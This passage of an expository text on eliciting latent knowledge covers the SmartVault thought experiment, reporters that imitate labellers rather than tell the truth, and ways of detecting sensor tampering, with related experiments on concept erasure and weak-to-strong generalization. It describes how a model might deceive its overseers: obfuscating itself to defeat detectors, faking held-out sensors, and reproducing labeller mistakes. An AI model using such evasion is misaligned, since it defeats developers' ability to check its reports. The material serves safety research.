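The breaker replies that penalising each step of computation favours a reporter that stops as soon as it has a good enough argument for its answer. An honest reporter would say "safe" only after finding an argument that the diamond really is safe. A faster reporter could say "safe" after finding an argument that either the diamond will be safe or the labeller will believe it is. If this saves time anywhere in the training set, the penalty favours the faster reporter, which still matches the labels because the labeller is right in all the training cases.

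Christiano and colleagues then imagine a very competent thief who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens. The thief will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out.

| Stage of the predictor's calculation | Is the diamond gone? | What will the labeller believe? | Direct translator | Early-stopping reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief enters | Not yet known | Not yet known | Reads on | Reads on |
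| The thief rigs the camera | Not yet known | That the diamond is safe | Reads on | Answers "safe" |
| The thief finds no risk of detection and takes the diamond | Yes | That the diamond is safe | Answers "gone" | Has already answered |

In the ripped-screen example, the predictor could work out what really happened before working out what the labeller would believe. Here the order is reversed, because the thief makes sure of what the labeller will believe before deciding whether to steal. An early-stopping reporter therefore fails on the most careful kind of tampering.

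The SmartVault's own plan might contain the same steps a human thief would take, and the search would be more likely to find such a plan if this were the only kind of tampering that the reporter missed.

### Limiting which activations the reporter reads

Entrants to the 2022 contest tried other ways to let the reporter see the facts but not the labeller's evidence. The simplest penalizes the reporter for each activation it reads. This also fails in the case of the careful thief, because the activations that describe the rigged camera may be enough to predict the labeller's belief.

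A variation adds a second model, a reconstructor, which receives the same activations as the reporter and tries to rebuild part of the video. Training penalizes the reporter if the reconstructor succeeds, because a reporter with access to the video can simulate the labeller. But the reporter may be able to predict what the labeller believes from activations that are of little use for rebuilding the video. For example, knowing that the camera will show a safe diamond is enough to predict the labeller's answer, but it reveals little else about the video.

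Other entrants wanted to give the reporter a small, fixed set of activations for each question. This could work for a predictor that simulates the Game of Life cell by cell, because most questions about a given place and time could be answered from the nearby cells. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample was a predictor that keeps a list of statements about the world in an internal language. A statement's position in the list may depend on which other facts the predictor noticed first. A fixed set of activations might then contain nothing relevant, so developers would have to let the reporter search, which brings back the problem of the careful thief.

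The remaining proposal was to give many reporters different random subsets of the activations, in the hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. But simulators may need far fewer activations than translators. Suppose, for illustration, that a translator needs 100 particular activations and a simulator needs 10 others. If each activation has a 99% chance of being in the subset, the translator gets everything it needs about 37% of the time and the simulator about 90% of the time, so about 90% of the subsets that allow translation also allow simulation. If the chance falls to 50%, subsets that allow translation become too rare to expect one among any realistic number of reporters.

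### Compressing the predictor's state

Developers could train a compressor to turn the predictor's state into a short code *Z*, instead of choosing among activations. The reporter would have to answer a set of questions from *Z* alone. Training would either make *Z* as short as possible or penalise the compressor whenever a reconstructor could rebuild the video from *Z*. Without the video, the reporter should be unsure what the labeller would conclude, so answering honestly might be its best policy.

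The compressor can defeat this by simulating the labeller itself. It computes the probability the labeller would assign to each combination of answers to *S* and stores these probabilities as compactly as possible. This code reveals nothing about the video beyond what the answers imply, so the reconstructor fails. It is also shorter than an honest code, because it leaves out everything about the predictor's state that means nothing to the labeller.

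The Alignment Research Center conceded that the weak point of this reply is the computation it needs. The most direct method lists every possible world, and approximations that need less computation exist only in some settings. The organisers expected the best compressor to do something like direct translation in some places and something more like simulation in others. Developers could not easily tell which places were which.

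### Mind-blindness

To simulate the labeller, a reporter needs the labeller's evidence and a model of how the labeller thinks. One family of contest entries aimed to remove that model by penalising any reporter whose internal state helps to predict the labeller. One entrant called this aim "mind-blindness", a term from psychology for difficulty in working out what other people think.

The Alignment Research Center describes several ways to measure how much the reporter, the part of the model that answers questions, simulates the labeller. Developers could train a detector to predict the labeller's behaviour from the reporter's activations. They could also measure how much they must alter the reporter before it predicts people well, or look for structural similarities between the reporter and a known model of people.

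All of these methods need a definition of predicting people that separates it from answering questions well, because even an honest reporter agrees with the labeller on easy questions. The detector might therefore have to predict either the labeller's answers to questions they are unsure about, which developers leave out of the reporter's training set, or the labeller's own estimates of how unsure they are. The penalty has to apply to the activations, because a simulator could hide its model of people by giving bad answers to questions about them.

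The counterexample is a deliberately scrambled, or obfuscated, simulator. For any reporter there is a more complicated version that gives the same answers but is very hard to adapt to another task. Cryptographers study an extreme case called indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides a program's workings so well that an outsider can learn little except by running it. The Alignment Research Center noted that many people think this is possible, and that much simpler scrambling would be enough to defeat these proposals.

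If simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, a scrambled simulator can still be simpler and faster than a translator. The detector finds nothing useful in the scrambled simulator, because unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. An honest reporter and a scrambled simulator can therefore both get a low score from the detector. Using the detector in training may even encourage scrambling, since any change that confuses the detector lowers the loss.

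Christiano and colleagues proposed a related penalty for reporters that work with many predictors. A translator might find the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, so it would produce gibberish if attached to a different predictor. A simulator reads only the video, so it would work with any predictor that stores video in the same way and would be penalised.

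A bad reporter can get around this penalty by memorising what its predictor looks like. Before each answer, it checks a random detail of the predictor. If the detail doesn't match, it gives a nonsensical answer, and otherwise it simulates the labeller. The reporter then works with only one predictor, as the penalty requires. Memorising the predictor is easy if the predictor is simple to describe, for example if it applies the same few physical laws to a huge number of atoms. Two contest entries extended the penalty to reporters that developers could easily modify to work with other predictors, but a scrambled version of the same bad reporter avoids the extended penalty too.

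Christiano and colleagues would still use these penalties in their emergency plan, which is to train many different reporters. They would train some with the downstream penalty and others with a mixture of penalties on size, running time and compatibility with many predictors.

Making a reporter unable to infer what people believe may also impair its use of language. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) examines which parameters of language models matter for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe. In a typical test, Sam finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the model has to work out what Sam thinks is inside. A human simulator does something very similar when it works out what a person would believe after watching a video of a rigged vault. Altering as little as 0.001% of the parameters significantly changed the models' performance, so the ability depends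 on a small part of the network. But the same changes also impaired language understanding, because these parameters affect how the model keeps track of word positions. A reporter that answers in words might therefore need many of the parameters that developers want it to do without.

### An adversary that already knows the secret

All these penalties need a test of whether a model is really ignorant of something. *Policy restrictions and Secret keeping AI*, a forum post, offers a strict definition. Let *X* be the secret and *a* the AI's action. The AI may use only those policies for which P(*a* | *X* = *x*) is the same for every possible value *x*. Anyone who shares the AI's prior beliefs and sees only its actions then learns nothing about the secret. For example, the AI cannot use a secret password even after seeing someone type it, and if the secret is how human psychology works, it cannot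 use psychology to manipulate people.

The post lists several problems with this definition. An AI can leak a password by flipping a public coin for each bit and writing down the bit unchanged for heads and reversed for tails. The written message reveals nothing on its own, but anyone who saw the coins can decode it.

A strict rule can also make the AI useless. Suppose the AI runs the security system for a vault with a secret combination. A burglar tries combinations from 0 to 500 and leaves when one works or after reaching 500. Whether the burglar is still there depends on the combination, so the AI cannot acknowledge the burglar without revealing something about the combination.

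A comment under Christiano's post *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* turns the idea into a training game. An adversary tries to extract facts about *X* from the model's activations, and training adjusts the model until the adversary fails. The game measures leakage only if the adversary does not already know *X*. If *X* is a password, developers can easily ensure this by choosing a new random one for every run.

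Facts about people in general are the same in every run, and nobody can repeat the training in many worlds where people are different. If developers train the adversary to answer questions about people, it can learn the answers directly and succeed without reading anything from the model. If they give it little training or computing power, it may fail only because the model has disguised the information. The commenter found no way out of this dilemma but remained interested in whether some version of the approach could work.

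The game is better defined for facts that vary from case to case, because an adversary cannot memorise them. Examples are what a labeller would conclude from a particular video and the gender of a particular author. Researchers have experimented with this kind of removal for years to stop classifiers from relying on gender or race.

### Experiments on removing an attribute

In an early cautionary study, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small network to turn tweets into lists of numbers, and a classifier to use these numbers for a simple task, such as judging whether a tweet was positive or negative. At the same time, they trained an adversary to predict the gender, age or race of the tweet's author from the numbers, and trained the network to make the adversary fail. They used dialect as a proxy for race. The datasets were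 balanced, so random guessing would score 50%.

The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50%, which looked like success. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new attacker of the same design on the same data.

| Main task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy with no adversary in training | Adversary's accuracy in training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
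| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | about 50% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | about 50% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | about 50% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | about 50% | 57.3% |

On new tweets, the attacker's accuracy in the first of these settings rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties helped in some settings but not others. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its main task. Part of the leak seems to have come from rare words, which had too little influence on training to lose their association with one group.

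So the adversary's failure was poor evidence that the information had been removed, even though the attacker had no more computing power than the adversary. This supports the worry about scrambled simulators, although these networks were tiny by today's standards. Elazar and Goldberg advised developers to always test with a separately trained attacker.

Later researchers moved from adversaries to direct measures of statistical dependence. Some earlier methods were proven to work, but only against linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested several methods against more flexible probes. The best earlier method left the probes 12 to 14 percentage points above chance on activations from models fine-tuned for the main task, and 8 to 12 points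 above chance on those from unmodified models. Their method, Obliviator, repeatedly transforms the activations to reduce a measure of dependence that reaches zero only when the activations and the attribute being removed are independent. It brought the probes down to about chance.

This lowered accuracy on the main task, though less for more capable models. On a dataset of short biographies, Akbari and colleagues removed gender while trying to preserve which of 28 professions each person had. Accuracy on professions fell only mildly when they used activations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and guided the removal with profession labels. This suggests that some of the loss comes from how a particular model mixes information about gender and profession.

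*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) used a different method that also brought probes close to chance in some settings. The method keeps only some dimensions of the activations, and the fewer it keeps, the harder the attribute is to recover.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to turn the activations *X* into a code *Z*, and a decoder to rebuild *X* from *Z* and the attribute *C*. The loss is the rebuilding error plus a penalty on dependence between *Z* and *C*. Because the decoder receives *C* separately, *Z* can drop the attribute and keep everything else. On the biographies, their method preserved more information about professions than Obliviator did at similar levels of gender leakage.

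| Model that produced the activations | Probe's accuracy on gender | Accuracy on professions, Simai and colleagues | Accuracy on professions, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% (roughly chance) | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | about 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

Simai and colleagues also prove that if the decoder rebuilds *X* perfectly and *Z* is fully independent of *C*, then *Z* retains as much information about *X* as any code independent of *C* can. The proof does not show that training will reach this ideal, and it assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping. When they relaxed this assumption slightly in simulations, performance dropped only a little.

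The assumption fails badly for a reporter, because the attribute to remove (what the labeller would believe) and the information to keep (what is true) always agree in its training set. A code that contains no information about the labeller's belief therefore contains none about the truth either.

In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, even a partial link between sentiment and race made race easier for an attacker to predict. When they made 80% of the tweets in one sentiment class come from one racial group and 80% of the other class from the other group, the attacker's accuracy with no adversary in training rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. The standard adversary reduced it only to 60.6%, and some larger adversaries were much less effective. Akbari and colleagues also found that removal reduced accuracy more when the data was skewed in this way.

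To separate belief from truth, developers would need cases in which the labeller is wrong, with a record of both what the labeller believed and what really happened. They could get these by staging a few thefts, but they could then also train the reporter directly on the true answers. The staged thefts would still include only tricks that people had thought of.

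## Giving the labeller evidence the model lacks

Someone who stages a theft knows how it ended without relying on the camera. Several designs build on this by giving the labeller information that the video doesn't show, while leaving the reporter's structure unchanged. Labellers also need such information outside the SmartVault. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) argues that deception can result whenever developers train a model on feedback from people who see only part of the situation.

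In the notation used earlier, *v* is the video and actions, *z* is the predictor's internal state and *s* is the state of the world. Let *e* be the labeller's extra evidence. The label is now

Answer(*q*, P(*s* | *v*, *e*))

A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer works from P(*s* | *v*) and gets some of these labels wrong, which raises its loss. A direct translator gets them right if the predictor has inferred what happened. But *z* may contain enough information to reconstruct *e*, in which case a reporter can simulate the better-informed labeller. Most of the counterexamples below work this way.

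Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, compare extra evidence to a telescope. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope. Better evidence can likewise let a labeller give direct feedback on something they previously had to guess. But Friedl and colleagues prove that if the labeller never errs in training but would err in some situation outside it, a training method may produce a simulator of the labeller when it has no preference among models that do equally well in training. Better evidence makes such situations rarer, but such a method is guaranteed not to produce a simulator only if there are none. The theorem does not cover methods that inspect a model's internals and penalise some structures.

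### The operator writes the labels

In the simplest design, a trusted person runs the vault by hand, tries to fool a colleague who watches the video, and then writes the labels. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The watcher, who is just as clever, thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera.

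A reporter that simulates the watcher makes the same mistake and is penalized for it. But another reporter could reason more thoroughly with the watcher's concepts, checking all hundred weaknesses. Doing this perfectly would take too much computation, so the breaker proposes a reporter that does it as well as it can. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is enough to match the translator in training. If the predictor correctly foresees a normal-looking video after the hack, it must have identified the weakness, and the reporter can identify it too. If the predictor missed the hack, the translator will also get the answer wrong.

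| | What the answer rests on | Answer when the operator uses weakness 9 | Answer when the AI uses physics unknown to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watcher | Weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 | No tampering | No tampering |
| Reporter simulating the watcher | The same | No tampering | No tampering |
| Reporter reasoning thoroughly with human concepts | All 100 weaknesses | Tampering | No tampering |
| Direct translator | The predictor's state | Tampering | Tampering |

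The right-hand column shows the case that matters. The vault's AI might find that transistors corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to everyone. No operator can stage that attack on purpose, and one who stumbled on the right actions would understand it no better than the watcher. A reporter that predicts the operator's answer would therefore still say that nothing had happened.

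### Assistants that teach the labeller

If people don't know enough physics, AI systems could help them learn it. Two proposals for this are debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which a person with AI helpers trains a more capable AI, which then helps train the next. Both depend on splitting hard questions into parts small enough for a person to check. Nobody knows whether they can be made safe, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work as intended. The operator could then use the new physics to stage attacks that the previous bad reporter would miss.

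Their counterexample is that teaching people what the predictor knows may take too much computation. The predictor learns by gradient descent, while people learn from arguments and experiments, and nothing guarantees that the same amount of computation produces the same knowledge both ways. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a given protein folds as it does. The explaining model might take far more computation to train. The group wants a method that adds only a little to the computation needed to train an AI without safeguards. Within that limit, the assistants may bring people only part of the way to what the predictor knows. A reporter that simulates people with this partial knowledge fits all the labels and misses any attack those people would miss.

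This counterexample is weaker than the one about flaws in the camera. Christiano and colleagues concede that a builder might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. The Alignment Research Center adds that simulating such well-informed people may be too slow or complex for training to favour, or may give the right answer every time.

Some entrants to the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge proposed training a model on labels from people given more and more help, hoping that it would extrapolate to the truth. Let H(*n*) be a labeller who has had *n* rounds of help. A model trained on labels from H(1) to H(*N*) might instead learn to imitate H(*M*) for some *M* larger than *N*, a wiser labeller who can still be fooled. Tagging each label with its *n* rules this out, because the model then has to reproduce the particular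 mistakes of every stage. But it may do that by learning how the developers produce labels for each *n*. Its answer is then unpredictable for any *n* whose labels they could never produce.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests a small version of the tagging idea. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, using a deliberately flawed reward that favoured agreeing with wrong answers. Each training prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, but none used the lowest levels. After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all.

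| | Accepts a wrong answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without tags | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with tags in random order | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct tags | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Six of the nine runs with correct tags learned to follow the tag, and three stayed as sycophantic as before, a split that the average doesn't show. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles, each tagged with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. Even-handedness rose from 49.8% to 64.8%, though the model had scored 82.0% before this training.

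So a model can sometimes follow a description of an evaluator who is better than any it trained under. But these evaluators were easy to extrapolate to, because a stricter evaluator only has to stop rewarding agreement or slanted answers. In the SmartVault case, the model would have to extrapolate to a labeller who knows physics that no labeller in its training data knew.

### Adopting the model that predicts best

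The next idea is to let an automated search improve people's understanding directly. Christiano and colleagues call it imitative generalization. Let *Z* be a set of background beliefs about the world, and let (*x*, *y*) be the observations in a dataset. As *notes on learning the prior* sets it out, the search looks for

*Z*\* = the *Z* that maximises log P(*Z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *Z*)

P(*Z*) is how plausible people find the beliefs. P(*y* | *x*, *Z*) is how likely they would judge each observation to be, assuming the beliefs are true. Models trained on people's judgments estimate both, so nobody has to read the whole dataset. People then use *Z*\* to label new cases, and another model learns to copy those labels.

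Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, illustrates it with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow. A network might learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky. This rule fits the photographs as well as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf". People find the description of the dog much more plausible, so P(*Z*) is higher for it, and they then recognise huskies on grass.

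In the vault example, *Z*\* might include the missing facts about transistors. An operator who accepted them could stage the transistor attack and label it correctly. This works only if the new beliefs preserve the old concepts. The best-predicting *Z* might not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber", or it might keep the words but change what they mean, which is worse if nobody notices. An operator with such a *Z* could predict the video very well but still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. This is the same ontology mismatch as in the Game of Life example, but here it occurs within the labeller's own beliefs.

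Christiano and colleagues thought progress was still possible. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code, a computer to run it on, and a program that turns the result into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover that code themselves, but once they had it, they might need only a few years to find which parts correspond to the things they know, because the right match could be obvious once they saw it. The group wanted to explain how people would recognise the right match for any model, but had no answer. Searching for a match that fits a set of labelled cases could turn up a human simulator again.

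The size of *Z* is another difficulty, because *Z* may have to be as large as a library to do better than people. A person making a single prediction can look up the relevant passages, but judging P(*Z*) means judging the whole library, and a person can read very little of it. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks that *Z* will probably be a network's weights. *Notes on learning the prior* suggests that imitative generalization might then reduce to interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers mean.

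### Sensors the model is not asked about

Developers could also install a second set of cameras or microphones and show their readings to the labeller, without asking the predictor to predict them. Christiano's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives two reasons why this may fail. A model that simulates the labeller can also predict the hidden readings and then work out what a person would conclude from all the evidence, which need not take much more computation. The model may also discover with little computation that the sensors exist, by detecting them or by learning from the developers' past behaviour where they tend to put them. If it is unsure, it can predict what such a sensor would show and assume that the labeller saw it.

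*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) takes the same pessimistic view. Its trusted examples include no tampering, partly because labelling tampered examples would require a held-out measurement, and the researchers wanted methods that work even when that measurement can be fooled.

In another proposal, developers put a real sensor in a random place each time and train a model to predict its reading from its description. They then ask the model for the readings of many sensors that nobody installed. In training, however, every description belonged to a real sensor. If the model can tell that a described sensor does not exist, it may take this as a sign that something odd has happened to the data, and predict accordingly. The right answer is also unclear, because if the vault's AI seeks out and corrupts every sensor, it would have corrupted an imagined one too if it had been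 installed, and an accurate prediction might be the corrupted reading.

Labellers could instead run experiments afterwards, such as building an X-ray machine to check whether the room is empty. This fails if the tampering extends to the instruments or to the machinery that carries out the experiment. And if an AI designs the experiment, the experiment could create false evidence of tampering.

Exposing real tampering does not always take fewer steps than faking it. Christiano's counterexample is an AI that spends 10*N* + 100 steps on tampering that takes *N* steps to undo. Exposing 200 steps of tampering takes 10 steps, but exposing 2,100 steps takes 200, which is longer than the quickest tampering from scratch. Judged by how many steps it takes to produce evidence of tampering, the most thoroughly rigged room would therefore look safer than an honest one.

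Developers can also give the labeller more evidence than the model by hiding random parts of the model's input while the labeller sees all of it. A model that simulates the labeller must then guess whether the hidden part gave the labeller a clue. The Alignment Research Center replied that such a model can make the best guess available, using the fact that developers keep only the cases in which the labeller was confident. This guessing takes extra computation, but any predictor working from incomplete input must do something similar.

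### Readings the planner is never scored on

All these schemes feed the hidden evidence into the labels, which rewards a reporter for anticipating it. In *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth uses held-out sensors without a reporter. The predictor learns to predict all the sensors, hidden ones included, but the planner, which chooses the vault's actions, is scored on the ordinary ones alone:

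*A*\* = the plan *A* that maximises E[*u*(ordinary readings after the plan) | *A*, ordinary readings before it]

The function *u* scores a plan only by how good its ordinary readings look, so two plans that produce the same ordinary readings get the same score, whether or not they also fake the hidden ones. If faking the hidden readings uses up resources that could make the faked ordinary readings more reliable, the planner will choose a plan that does not fake the hidden ones. Before running a plan, developers compare the predicted ordinary and hidden readings, and a mismatch suggests tampering.

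A plan can still fool the hidden sensors by accident. If a hidden camera hangs beside an ordinary one, a screen some distance in front of them will block both. Commenters on the post expected this to get worse as the number of ordinary cameras grows, because the easiest way to fool a grid of them is a counterfeit diamond, which fools the hidden cameras too. Hidden sensors of a different type, such as a scale under the pedestal, would be harder to fool by accident.

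A human thief is more of a problem, because a thief does want to fool every sensor. Wentworth suggests looking for details the thief doesn't know, such as a tiny flaw in the diamond. If the flaw is visible before a certain moment and missing afterwards, someone has probably put up a screen. This needs at least some footage of the real diamond. It also fails against a thief who knows the diamond perfectly, since the predicted readings are then the same with or without a theft. Wentworth had no solution for that case, and noted that the predictor might not even compute whether the diamond was gone. A thief who can run the system can evade it more easily by seeing what it predicts and doing something else.

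The check also loses value with repeated use, as Kumar and Garrabrant's inspections do. A commenter pointed out that developers who revise a design after each failure may end up with one that fools both sets of sensors. Wentworth agreed that the check can be used about once. Another commenter thought its value would fall more gradually, since each failure is evidence that the developers' approach tends to produce faking.

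To illustrate with made-up figures how quickly this could happen, suppose the developers' general approach is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and each new design is a fresh attempt within it.

| Approach | Design is honest | Design fakes only the ordinary sensors | Design fakes both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Unsound | 5% | 75% | 20% |

A design that passes the check has a 77% chance of being honest if it is the first one tried, 50% if one design failed before it, and 29% if two did. These figures are generous because they leave out the chance that developers use what they learned from a failure to get past the check. Developers could hold back several sets of sensors and open them one at a time, but the first commenter feared that a team planning to use the check repeatedly would keep adjusting its design until it passed. The commenter wanted a team to have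 a strong argument for its design beforehand and to start over if the design ever failed.

### What makes a secret useful

The labeller's secret has to be easy to create and hard for the model to infer. Encryption is the extreme example, since an operator who encrypts a message they wrote already knows the text, while an equally able watcher might take impossibly long to recover it. The labeller can also invent the scene and keep secret that it never happened.

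Secrets also need to change often. A model can learn the position of a fixed hidden camera once and use it from then on, but if the position is chosen at random for each episode, the model has to work it out again every time. One commenter on Wentworth's post suggested adding a scratch or watermark to the camera's picture, which a thief could not learn by studying the diamond. But if the mark never changed, it would appear in every video the predictor trained on, so the predictor could learn it.

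If a secret is meant to shape the reporter, the predictor must still be able to uncover it, which rules out encrypted messages. But a secret used only to catch tampering can be one the model has no way to uncover. Developers could, for instance, wait until the planner has fixed its plan and then make the vault's lights flicker in a random pattern, which a film prepared in advance would not show. But they could check for the right flicker only after the plan had run, by which time the diamond might be gone.

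## Label mistakes and added noise

Penalties on a reporter's size, speed or how much it reads can decide between the direct translator and the human simulator when both fit the data equally well. A labeller's mistakes can make the simulator fit better, and enough of them can outweigh the penalty. Even a labeller with hidden cameras and honest AI assistants will sometimes make mistakes. The harm depends on whether those mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn.

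### Random and systematic mistakes

No reporter can predict random mistakes, such as a labeller occasionally pressing the wrong key, because nothing in the video or the question shows when they will happen. But a human simulator can learn to reproduce a labeller's systematic mistakes, such as believing a diamond is real whenever one appears in a video.

Suppose developers have 100,000 yes/no labels, and systematic mistakes make 1% of them wrong. They can compare two reporters by adding the bits needed to describe each one to the bits needed to correct its predictions so that they match the labels. The number of correction bits is the reporter's training loss, added up over all the labels.

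A perfect simulator needs no corrections. An honest reporter that allows for errors by giving its answer a probability of 99% needs log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits, for each of the 99,000 correct labels and log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.64 bits, for each of the 1,000 wrong ones, which totals about 8,080 bits. The simulator therefore has the shorter total description if adding a model of the labeller makes it less than 8,080 bits longer than the honest reporter before corrections are counted. A simulator that predicts only half of the mistakes still saves about 3,540 bits. If all 1,000 mistakes were random, the simulator would need as many bits for corrections as the honest reporter.

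Developers could try to obscure the pattern by flipping some labels at random. If they flip 10%, the simulator disagrees with 10% of the labels and the honest reporter with 10.8%. Both now incur a large penalty for corrections, but the difference between their penalties is much smaller.

| Share of labels flipped | Simulator's saving with 100,000 labels | Labels needed to bring the saving back to 8,080 bits |
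|---|---|---|
| None | 8,080 bits | 100,000 |
| 10% | 2,490 bits | 325,000 |
| 25% | 780 bits | 1.03 million |
| 40% | 120 bits | 7 million |

The saving reaches zero only when developers flip half of the labels, which leaves the labels with no information. The saving also grows in proportion to the number of labels, so collecting more data undoes the effect of the noise. Flipping 10% of the labels reduces the saving about as much as throwing away all but 31,000 of them. Noise doesn't help if the simulator is already the simpler program, as in Christiano's made-up figures of 1,000 bits for imitation and 10,000 for honesty.

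Experiments also show that random mistakes do less harm than patterned ones. If developers randomly flip fewer than half of the yes/no labels, the correct answer is still the more common one, so a model with enough data can learn it. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on improving vision-language models while they are in use, cites a 2013 result by Natarajan and colleagues that errors unrelated to the input don't change which model is best, even at substantial rates. But further training reinforces errors that cluster where the model already fails.

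*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) compares training on a model's own answers with training on randomly corrupted ones. The researchers taught a model to add numbers of up to 10 digits, then trained it on its own answers to longer sums, and finally on 19-digit sums in which they had replaced some answers at random. The model still performed well with up to 80% of the data corrupted. Models trained on their own answers did worse than models trained on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy.

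Labellers' real mistakes seem closer to the harmful kind. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites a benchmark for finding names in text, on which real mistakes by experts, crowd workers and AI models were considerably harder to deal with than simulated ones.

### How many mistakes are too many

Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was tentatively hopeful about dealing with it in the machine learning of the time. But he expected trouble with sufficiently powerful AI, because he thought the best predictor of a set of labels would always include a model of the person who gave them.

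Christiano and colleagues treated labelling mistakes as a secondary problem for two main reasons. Training may produce a simulator even when every label is right. And if somebody found a regulariser that favoured the direct translator, it would still favour it despite a small number of mistakes. Nobody can say how small that number has to be without knowing the regulariser.

They estimated that if an honest reporter needs only 10,000 training examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 does no harm. If it needs a billion, the rate has to be about one in a billion. They thought this might be achievable with realistic care, although being extremely careful about every label could cost too much.

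Training a reporter on fewer examples would therefore help, but the obvious ways of doing so carry risks. For example, a reporter learns faster if it shares parts of the predictor, but those parts may include the predictor's model of people. A reporter would probably also need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where the translation is long compared with the predictor.

A reporter can also learn human mistakes when the labels are perfect. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post that came out of work with Christiano on his two-stage scheme, considers a predictor whose model of people includes how they reason in words, including their biases. An honest reporter could save bits by reusing that model's link between words and facts. The simplest way to reuse it would copy the biases too, and the reporter would then behave just like the simulator.

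### Evidence that models learn their labellers

Models were picking up the habits of individual labellers before large chatbots existed. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used BERT, a language model close to the state of the art at the time, to study three datasets of language questions written by crowd workers. A few workers had written most of the examples, especially in the two smaller datasets.

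They first gave the model an identifier for the person who wrote each example. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the rise on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be due to chance. They then tested the model on examples by people whose work was not in its training data, and compared the results with those on a random sample of the same size.

| Dataset | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier | Largest drop on unseen writers |
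|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | 23 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | 10 points |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | 5 points |

On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for every group of unseen writers tested, but on the other two datasets it fell for only about half of the groups. The model could also often identify an example's writer from the text alone. For the most productive OpenBookQA writer, who had written 24% of the examples, its F1 score was 0.8. F1 combines the share of a writer's examples that the model finds with how often it is right when it attributes an example to that writer, and a perfect score is 1.

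Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of an unseen writer's examples into the training set to check whether the unseen writers had simply written harder questions. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the questions were not inherently hard. But the workers had written the questions as well as the answers, so the model was mostly learning how people write rather than what they believe, which a human simulator has to learn.

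Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came closer to this at OpenAI by using a small model as the labeller. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap the larger model closed between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy it would have reached with true labels. A score of 0% means it only matched the small model, and 100% means it did as well as it would have with true labels.

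On 22 language tasks, the larger student models recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the students usually recovered only about 10%. The students did better than their supervisors but must also have reproduced some of their mistakes, because they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right.

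The copying got worse during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires true labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained only to fit the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly, as one would also expect from the arithmetic in bits.

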